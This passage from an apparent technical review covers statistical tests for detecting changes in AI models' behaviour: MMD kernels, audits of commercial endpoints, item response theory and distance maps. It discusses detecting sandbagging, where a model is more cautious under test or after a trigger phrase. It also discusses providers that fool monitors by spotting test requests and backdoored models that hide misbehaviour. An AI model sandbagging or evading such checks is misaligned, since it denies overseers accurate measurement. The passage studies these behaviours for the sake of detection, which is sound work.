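For Models A and B, the squared MMD is $0.0324\,(1-a)^2$, where $a$ is the similarity of two transcripts that differ in one flag. With a tiny bandwidth, $a$ is almost zero and the kernel acts like exact matching. With a bandwidth of 1, $a$ is 0.37 and the squared MMD is 0.013, which is still easy to detect with 500 transcripts per model. With a bandwidth of 10, $a$ is 0.99 and the squared MMD is 0.000003, about a fifth of the noise. With a very wide bandwidth, the MMD behaves almost like a comparison of averages, even though the kernel is still characteristic.

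The median rule, the usual default, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between results in the pooled sample. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) describes it as a heuristic based on the scale of the data and suggests designing kernels for the particular subject.

The rule can fail on behaviour scores. In the pooled sample from A and B, 73% of pairs have no flag in either transcript, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian formula would divide by zero. The same problem occurs in any audit where most transcripts get the lowest score on everything. One solution is to use the median of the nonzero distances, which is 1 here.

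### Why power falls in high dimensions

Kernel tests can lose power as dimensions are added. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) showed that the true MMD can shrink with more dimensions, so an estimation error of the same size can hide it. Kernel tests once had a reputation for coping well with many dimensions, partly because this error does not grow as dimensions are added.

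Ramdas and colleagues also found that some earlier simulations had made the problem easier as the dimension grew. Suppose two bell curves differ by one unit in the mean of one variable. A researcher who adds variables can give each new one the same mean in both curves or shift it by one unit as well. Shifting the new variables adds evidence with each one, so power hardly falls. Ramdas and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant instead, which happens when the new variables are not shifted. This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so each result then provides the same amount of evidence on average, however many variables there are. In their simulations with constant divergence, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

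For the one-unit shift with a Gaussian kernel, the median rule chooses a bandwidth close to the square root of the number of dimensions $d$, and the squared MMD falls roughly as $1/d$. The formula gives about 0.033 in 10 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000. With the bandwidth fixed at 1, the value in 100 dimensions is below 10<sup>−24</sup>. No other bandwidth tested on this shift had higher power than the median rule. However, the median rule did badly with a Laplace kernel on Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a bandwidth proportional to $d$ worked better there.

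Some of these simulations went up to 2,000 dimensions, far more than the few dozen scores a judge usually assigns. But when the two distributions differed in the variance of one variable, power fell substantially within about 35 dimensions, close to the 36 behaviours in the first release of Petri. The loss is probably smaller for correlated scores than for the independent variables in these simulations.

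More data can compensate for the power that the MMD test loses in high dimensions. *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test* (Reddi and Ramdas) analyses how a faster version of the test performs when two distributions differ only in their means. At a constant signal-to-noise ratio, its power approaches 100% if the number of samples grows faster than the number of dimensions.

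### Combining several kernels

An evaluator who doesn't know which bandwidth suits the change might try ten and report the most striking result. As with histogram bins, this makes false alarms far too common (*Meta Two-Sample Testing*, 2021). The usual remedy, including for neural-network kernels, is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, but this leaves less data for each step.

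MMDAgg, a test that Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, avoids splitting the data by running the MMD test at many bandwidths and reporting a difference if any result exceeds its threshold. A Bonferroni correction for ten bandwidths would run each test at the 0.5% level, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring bandwidths give nearly the same result. MMDAgg uses resampled data to find the most lenient thresholds that still keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In the paper's experiments on images, it had almost as much power as tests that use neural networks.

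*MMD-Fuse* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) instead combines the MMD values from several kernels into one statistic, so a single permutation test is enough. Both methods are still standard baselines for new tests, as in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026).

There are also theoretical reasons not to rely on one kernel. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reviews results showing that a test whose kernel stays fixed as the sample grows is not minimax optimal against several natural classes of differences, meaning that other tests can reliably detect smaller differences in the worst case. However, combining kernels does not help if none of them is sensitive to the change that matters.

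### Detecting altered models with the Hamming kernel

Gao and colleagues tested how well different kernels detect changes in a language model's text. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Answers to different prompts get a similarity of zero, so the test needs several answers to each prompt.

The Hamming kernel is not characteristic. Its features record which token appears at each position, so the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens occur together. The kernel gives an MMD of exactly zero for Models A and B when applied to the deception and sabotage flags instead of tokens.

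For their main experiment, Gao and colleagues took 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages and had models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They compared five Llama and Mistral models with altered versions, some with compressed weights and others that added a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text. The researchers repeated this with ten sets of prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

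With an average of only 10 answers per prompt from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. The exact-match kernel is characteristic, yet it did far worse. In one comparison of the two kernels, the power was as follows:

| Prompts | Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, five languages | Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Wikipedia, five languages | Exact match | 4% | 5% | 4% |
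| Programming tasks | Hamming | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Programming tasks | Exact match | 46% | 77% | 16% |

On the Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match kernel did no better than a test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time, because two long continuations are almost never identical. It did better on programming, probably because models more often give the same short solution twice.

Answer length had a similar effect on the chi-squared and L1 tests, which also count identical answers. At a fixed sample size, their power rose slightly as answers grew from one token to five, then fell steeply. The Hamming test kept its power much better up to 50 tokens, since two answers can match at up to 50 positions.

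The Hamming kernel's main weakness was in detecting half-precision weights, which use 16 bits each instead of 32. Its power was low at 10 answers per prompt and rose slowly with more. Other tests eventually detected this change every time, which suggests that half precision changes the text in ways that frequencies at single positions hardly reflect. The results also varied widely between models, with power against 4-bit weights at 100% for three of the Llama models but 12% for Google's Gemma-2 9B.

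In further experiments, the Hamming test detected one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected a change in temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5.

### What the audit of commercial services found

Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test to audit 31 commercial endpoints (particular models as served by particular companies), covering nine companies and four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the half-precision versions of Meta's weights, because companies commonly serve models at half precision. They repeated each test on ten samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and required a difference in at least five. Testing one endpoint on one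 type of prompt cost less than $1.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

The 20 endpoints that passed may not all have served Meta's weights. APIs return text, not tokens, so the researchers had to compare answers character by character, which lowers the test's power. Requiring a difference from both reference versions lowers it further. When they ran the full procedure on models they had altered themselves, it detected 4-bit weights every time for all four Llama models, but it detected 8-bit weights in 0% of trials for Llama-3 8B and 12% for Llama-3.1 8B. In a simpler test that compared Llama-3 8B with only the full-precision version, increasing the number of answers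 per prompt from 10 to 50 raised the power against 8-bit weights from 30% to 96%.

### Any difference, or a difference in behaviour

A test on text can detect any change in the text, whether or not the change matters. On programming tasks, the audit found a difference in every trial for both Fireworks' and Perplexity's versions of Llama-3.1 8B. Fireworks' version solved 68% of the tasks and Perplexity's solved 6%, compared with 67% for Meta's full-precision weights. The test results alone could not show that only Perplexity's version had become much less accurate.

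The size of the MMD is only slightly more informative than the verdict. Across pairs of versions, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that users examine the answers by hand when the estimate is large. Some large distances had little to do with accuracy, because two models can fail the same tasks in different ways. In one pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

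A safety evaluator can change the question by changing the kernel. If the only feature is whether an answer passes an automatic check, the test compares pass rates. If the kernel takes a judge's deception and sabotage scores, an update that only changes how the model greets people should have no effect on the MMD, provided that the greeting doesn't influence the judge. She can also give some behaviours more weight:

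$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2\Big).$$

A larger weight $w_i$ makes two transcripts less similar when they differ on behaviour $i$. As with an overall score, the weights are a judgement about which differences matter. The test ignores any behaviour whose weight is zero.

The MMD also stays the same if the two models are swapped, so it doesn't show how behaviour changed. To find that out, the evaluator can calculate each transcript's average similarity to the new model's results and subtract its average similarity to the old model's. With the exact-match kernel and Model B as the new version, the difference is +0.09 for a transcript with both flags or neither, and −0.09 for one with exactly one flag. It makes sense to read the new model's transcripts with both flags first, since they show it lying about sabotage.

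Evaluators who want to detect any change in a model's behaviour can test its text directly, without a judge or a list of behaviours. Such a test can reveal changes that nobody thought to score, so it is suitable for deciding when to repeat safety tests.

### Monitoring services for changes

An alarm is most useful if it runs continuously, but the Hamming test is expensive for this. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that running it every hour would cost $146 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their log-probability tracking costs $0.14 and uses the single letter "x" as its prompt. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, the statistic is

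$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|,$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens that the API listed. A permutation test gives the threshold.

Log-probabilities contain much more information than the tokens a model outputs. Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small models. It reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the Hamming test. The AUC is the probability that the statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. All the methods tested had difficulty with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

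They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service offering access to many providers, reported the log-probabilities the method needs.

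*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for broken ties between a model's most probable tokens, using only the output tokens. The researchers found prompts that produce ties for 78% of 131 endpoints. Each check sends five of these prompts three times and computes the average total variation distance from the earlier answers. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.90. A version of the Hamming test with randomness set to its minimum reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

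In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The notice is better evidence than the log-probability study could offer, but it confirms only one of the eight changes.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare the content of short answers. For each fingerprint, their system sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

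$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

This is the MMD formula with the negative distance as the kernel, so there is no bandwidth to choose. For the flags of Models A and B, it gives 0.019. Permutation tests turn the total into a p-value, and the system combines the p-values from successive fingerprints until the evidence for a change is strong enough.

In controlled trials with hourly fingerprints, the system detected a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, 8-bit compression and a change of serving software at the first fingerprint after each change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. Leshin and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate over long periods, though the system raised no alarms before each change or after detecting it.

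They also monitored several companies that served the Chinese model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version triggered an alarm, while the version from Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Constant alarms could mean that a provider sends requests to a mix of hardware and software, rather than that it keeps replacing the model. In December, the system reported a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. That alarm was correct, but it was not evidence that the model had become less safe.

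A dishonest provider can weaken any test based on outputs by recognising the monitoring requests and answering only those with the original model.

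## Placing many models on a few common dimensions

Kernel tests compare two models at a time. If evaluators have run the same evaluations on dozens of models, they can see which scores rise and fall together across models. For example, if models that deceive more also sabotage more, one score per model can replace two with little loss of information. Evaluators can look for such shared dimensions in average scores using factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. Item response theory uses the results on individual prompts instead, and distance maps use the text of the answers.

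### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of average scores, with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. The analyst rescales every column to have a variance of 1, so $k$ behaviours have a total variance of $k$. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with a component, and the square of the loading is the share of the behaviour's variance that the component explains. For example, if two behaviours have a correlation of 0.6, the first component is proportional to their sum and explains 80% of the total variance, and the second is proportional to their difference and explains the other 20%.

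Factor analysis treats the shared dimension as the source of the correlations. With one factor, model $m$'s score on behaviour $b$ is

$$z_{mb}=\lambda_b F_m+e_{mb},$$

where $F_m$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_b$ is the loading, and $e_{mb}$ is the part specific to that behaviour. The correlation between two behaviours should then equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the real correlations differ too much from these products, the analyst needs more factors.

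Some components may reflect only chance, so analysts need a rule for how many to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables with unrelated columns, each the same size as the real table, and extract components from each in the same way. They keep a component from the real table only if it has more variance than the component of the same rank in 95% of the random tables.

Petrova and Burden applied PCA to their judge's scores for 24 models on 37 behaviours. The first component accounted for 22.28 of the 37 units of variance, or 60.2%, and the next for 7.8%. Only the first component exceeded its threshold from random tables, which was 5.34. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment has a general factor, similar to the g factor that psychologists infer from intelligence tests.

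They also cite an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, which measures how consistently a set of scores ranks the same models. These figures largely express the same fact. If every pair of the 37 behaviours had a correlation of exactly 0.54, the first component would explain 55% of the variance and alpha would be 0.978. The figures are good evidence that these 24 models differ along a common dimension, but they don't show what causes it. Developers who train a model not to deceive probably also train it not to sabotage, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. A judge biased towards a model's style could also raise all of its scores.

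The evidence against a second dimension is weaker. The first component has 22.28 units of variance, which leaves only 14.72 for all the others. In the random tables no component is nearly as dominant, so more variance is left for the later ones, and any second dimension in the real data is hard to detect by comparison.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, but at −0.113 the loading is too small to show how self-preservation relates to general alignment. It corresponds to about 1% of the variance, and with 24 models, two unrelated scores often have a correlation of this size. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that models with better general alignment show less self-preservation. But 5 is the best score on their scale, so a negative loading would mean that generally better models handle self-preservation slightly worse.

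The general factor captures little of the variation in behaviours that load weakly on it. Sandbagging has a loading of 0.232, so the factor explains only 5% of its variance. If an update lowered a model's sandbagging score by three standard deviations and changed nothing else, the model's position on the first component would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations. The method also starts from averages, so it would put Models A and B from the earlier example, which have equal rates of deception and sabotage, at the same point.

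Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators could use a few behaviours as proxies for the rest. That might work for a rough ranking of models, but it is riskier for comparing a model before and after an update, because behaviours that vary together across different developers' models may not change together when one developer retrains one model.

### Item response theory

An average treats every prompt alike, although refusing a crude request for bomb-making instructions shows less than refusing one disguised as a chemistry lesson. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, allows for such differences. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $m$ responds safely to prompt $j$ is

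$$P=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The ability $\theta_m$ is the model's general tendency to respond safely. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model responds safely to prompt $j$ half the time, and the discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. If a model's ability is one unit above a prompt's difficulty, it responds safely 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5. Software estimates these parameters from a table of safe and unsafe responses. Unlike pass rates, the abilities are on a common scale even if the models answered different prompts.

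*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 prompts called Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread, which Spagliardi and colleagues regard as extra resolution among the safest models, comes from the change of scale. Pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% look close, but on 1,000 prompts they mean 43 unsafe answers and one. The abilities also put the models in almost the same order as the pass rates, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The estimate for a model with a single unsafe answer is based on very little evidence.

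Reliable estimates need results from many models. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. With so few models, a prompt can seem highly discriminating by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers split the models in half at random, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts from the AdvBench benchmark using one half, and re-estimated those prompts' discrimination using the other. On average, the prompts kept only 28% of their original estimated discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

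An ability estimate can't show that a model fails some prompts that are easy for similar models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured how much such irregularities matter. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 models, most of them at several randomness settings, and collected ten answers to each. Their version of the formula includes a term for prompts that are unexpectedly hard in a particular language. With this term, the formula ranked a safe response as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.8% without it. Some irregularities came from bad translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

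### One dimension, three or none

Studies differ on how many dimensions safety has. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted poorly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06) of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some criteria favoured two, so the only result they regard as robust is that there are at least two dimensions.

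Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found no dimension they would call a safety factor. They tested agents on several benchmarks, three of which had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent runs are unsafe, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The correlations between the three safety scores ranged from −0.33 to 0.30.

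| Source | Models | Scores | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours, all scored by one AI judge | One |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | Refusals of harmful requests in ten languages | One, but borderline on another benchmark |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight benchmarks, including harmless requests and truthfulness | Three, or at least two |
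| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Three agent benchmarks and two knowledge tests | None |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used only requests meant to be harmful, so they counted every refusal as safe, and their results mostly reflect a model's general readiness to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, where a refusal counts as a failure. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The same study also included TruthfulQA, which measures something other than readiness to refuse. Petrova and Burden's judge gives the top score only to answers that are both appropriate and helpful, so caution and helpfulness are harder to separate in their data.

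Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviours hides the conflict between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 well-chosen prompts to try to reproduce the models' ranking on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging. The reversed average is easier to reproduce from a few prompts, but a high value means that the model refuses a lot, including harmless requests, so using it as a safety score would be a mistake.

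The three factors coincide with the type of scoring, so scoring methods may also have shaped them. All four benchmarks on the refusal strictness factor use a language model as the judge. Both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are scored by searching the answers for fixed phrases. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which uses a text-similarity model, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a classifier. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests, so their placement on different factors is particularly suspicious. Evaluators could rescore the AdvBench answers with a language model and see whether AdvBench moves to the refusal strictness factor.

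Small samples of models are another source of disagreement. In an early set of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the share of safe runs that a model recognised in R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with the full set, removing one developer's models could move the correlation to −0.22 or 0.39.

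With so few models, whether a component passes parallel analysis can also depend on the kind of correlation used. Wang and colleagues' first component had 2.04 of the five units of variance with rank correlations, just below the threshold of about 2.18, but 2.44 with ordinary correlations, which would pass. Two of the five columns were knowledge tests, so even then the component would not have been a pure safety factor.

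Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations provide less independent evidence than 61 different models would, because configurations of the same model have nearly the same ability. When the researchers refitted their formula with one configuration per model, the ranking hardly changed, but a stable ranking doesn't prove that one dimension is enough.

Random variation in models' answers can hide a real dimension. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses from models that differed along exactly one dimension. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. This could partly explain why their result on the XSafety benchmark, which used one response per prompt, was borderline. The first dimension there had 3.3 times the variance of the next, close to their cut-off of 3. On MultiJail, with ten responses per prompt, it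 had 7.4 times as much.

Together, the results suggest that models differ in how readily they refuse harmful requests, and that one number can describe this difference fairly well. One number is not enough when the tests also cover harmless requests or truthfulness. The evidence for a third dimension is much weaker because it rests on a correlation of 0.58 between two benchmarks that share a scoring method.

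### How much safety scores overlap with capability

A general safety factor could simply measure how capable a model is. Petrova and Burden compared their factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests, and found a correlation of 0.72 over 19 models. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in their factor. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could explain anywhere from 16% to 78% of the variance.

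The overlap also depends on how evaluators score the answers. Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge verdicts in different ways and compared the results with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs recognised, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe runs recognised had a correlation of 0.16. R-Judge's official score, F1, had the strongest correlation, at 0.76. However, a program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested.

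AgentHarm can give weak models better safety scores because it measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models and one of the lowest scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 among 40.

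Some shared variation remained after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. Across 19 models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreak prompts, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result is consistent with a refusal dimension that is not just capability.

An evaluator who compares two versions of a model can report the capability change next to the safety change, so that readers can see whether the two rose together. Subtracting the effect of capability from the safety change is harder to justify, because a model that recognises that a request is manipulative is safer in that situation, even if it does so only because it understands the request better.

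### Shorter tests

Once IRT has estimated the parameters of each prompt, evaluators can ask only the most useful ones. The information that a prompt gives about a model's ability is

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j).$$

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 gives one unit of information about a model that passes it half of the time. If the prompt is three units easier, the model passes it 99.8% of the time and the information falls to about 0.01. In adaptive testing, a program picks the most informative prompt for the current ability estimate, records the result, updates the estimate and repeats.

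With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. These benchmarks have between 296 and 1,318 prompts, so the tests were 97 to 99% shorter. Any ten-prompt test would be as short, but choosing the prompts adaptively gave 18 to 34% less error than choosing them at random. With 50 prompts, however, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

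They also built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of their three factors, which is simpler because every model gets the same prompts. Selecting the prompts carefully helped most for truthfulness, where the rank correlation with the full results was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for random prompts. For refusal strictness it was 0.94 versus 0.90, and for contextual harm 0.89 versus 0.87.

Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive tests used 80 to 99.9% fewer prompts while reproducing the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90. The largest reduction was on AIR-Bench 2024, where the test used about six of the 5,694 prompts.

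Short tests work well for ranking models that differ a lot, but they are poor at detecting a small change after an update. The standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten perfectly matched prompts with a discrimination of 2 give a standard error of 0.32. Detecting a change between two such tests with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would require ability to shift by about 1.25 units. One unit is about one standard deviation of ability across models, so this would be a very large change for an update. Different prompts may also be difficult for new models, in which case the prompt parameters estimated from earlier models no longer apply.

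### Checking for what an ability estimate hides

Two models can have the same ability estimate but fail very different prompts. Suppose four prompts have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Two models each pass two of them, so both have an estimated ability of 0. If one passes the two easy prompts and fails the two hard ones, the formula gives this pattern a probability of 48%. If the other fails the easy prompts and passes the hard ones, its pattern has a probability of only 0.016%. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is for a model's estimated ability. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is

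$$l_z=\frac{\ell-\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\mathrm{SD}(\ell)},$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the pattern's probability, and the mean and standard deviation are those expected at that ability. A very low value means that the pattern is suspicious.

They used the person-fit test to look for sandbagging, which here means that a model is more cautious in a test than in normal use. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of unmodified models. It flagged 90% of runs with caution in one category and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs with caution on every prompt. A model that is more cautious on every prompt can look like an ordinary model with a higher ability.

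Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one reveals this kind of sandbagging. Caution on every prompt raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, while selective caution raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. Using 40 prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged 84% of the runs with caution on every prompt. With both tests, they caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind. The combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10%, because a model that fails either test is flagged. The older estimate must also be free of sandbagging, because a model that has always been extra cautious in tests will show no shift.

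A false-alarm rate of 10% is high when sandbagging is rare. If one in 20 audited models sandbags and the test catches 90% of the sandbagging models, only about a third of the flagged models are sandbagging. The detection rates come from about 30 runs of each kind, with models that followed an instruction. A model that learned in training to evade the test could be much harder to catch.

Neither test can reliably detect that a provider has replaced a model with another of similar ability. Ability estimates from 40 prompts distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark, but their scores differed on a median of 1,052 prompts. The last test therefore compares the new results with stored ones, prompt by prompt, and finds the reference model whose results agree most often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call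 this a response fingerprint. They collected 500 responses from each of 16 endpoints and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The test could not distinguish between two other catalogue entries, probably because they were the same model under two names.

The fingerprint depends on stable scoring. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the Do-Not-Answer prompts, a typical endpoint's scores changed on 2.8% of them. On TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can push an answer across the scoring threshold, scores changed on 25% of prompts. One endpoint's TruthfulQA scores differed on 33.6% of prompts from those of two months earlier. The researchers compared this with an expected 2.0% and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that conclusion looks less clear given that 25% is typical for this benchmark.

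### Distance maps

A distance map needs no judge and no list of behaviours. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, send the same $m$ prompts to every model, one or more times each. They turn each answer into an embedding and average the embeddings of each model's answers to each prompt. If $\bar x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s average for prompt $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $i'$ is, up to a constant factor,

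$$D_{ii'}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\|\bar x_{ij}-\bar x_{i'j}\|^2}.$$

Multidimensional scaling then places the models as points in a few dimensions so that the distances between points match these values as closely as possible. If three models are 3, 4 and 5 units apart, a flat map can show all three distances exactly, but a line can't. Classical multidimensional scaling gives the same map as a PCA of the averaged embeddings without rescaling.

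An average embedding, like an average score, discards the spread of a model's answers. A model that is always slightly rude can have the same position on the map as one that is polite half the time and abusive the other half, although a maximum mean discrepancy test on the individual answers could distinguish them. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that a map of averages may not give the best predictions of properties that depend on more than the average.

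They tested whether a model's neighbours on the map predict its safety, using 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models. They measured toxicity as the average score a classifier gave each model's answers, and measured bias in a similar way. They then hid one model's score at a time and used the nearest model's score as the prediction. With enough prompts, this was more accurate than predicting the average score of all the models or of the model's known relatives, such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

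Once someone has tested all the other models, predicting a new model's score from 200 prompts takes roughly a tenth of the time needed to test it on 2,000. A distance map is therefore useful for deciding which of many new models to test first. It can't replace the test, because a fine-tuned model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would probably appear right next to its safe parent and get the same predicted score.

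The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In another experiment, Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of a Llama 2 model and included questions about politics and government in the training data of half of them. They then used the map to try to identify those 25 models. Ten prompts about politics and government worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. An evaluator who wants to detect a change in deception should therefore include prompts that give the model a reason to deceive.

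### How many answers a map needs

Because a model's answers vary, every point on the map has some error. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, proved an upper bound on the error of the whole map. For $n$ models, $m$ prompts and $r$ answers per prompt, it depends on

$$\frac{c_1 n}{\sqrt{mr}}+\frac{c_2}{r},$$

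where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the prompts stay the same, the number of answers per prompt has to grow faster than the square of the number of models for the error to approach zero. Doubling the number of models then takes more than four times as many answers per prompt, and more than eight times as many answers in total.

Acharyya and colleagues checked the bound with two prompts and a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, from which they created up to 35 models with only four distinct average behaviours. With 20 models and 3,782 answers per prompt, the error was 0.008, below the bound of 0.018. Evaluators can't tell from this result how many answers they need, because the proof guarantees only that suitable constants exist. Acharyya and colleagues chose the value of one constant, 0.0005, for their simulations.

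Helm and colleagues used only one answer per prompt, and in that case the bound does not approach zero however many prompts they add. Their predictions could still work because of how random variation affects the distances. If $v_i$ is the average variance of model $i$'s answers to the same prompt, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{ii'}^2]=\Delta_{ii'}^2+\frac{v_i+v_{i'}}{r},$$

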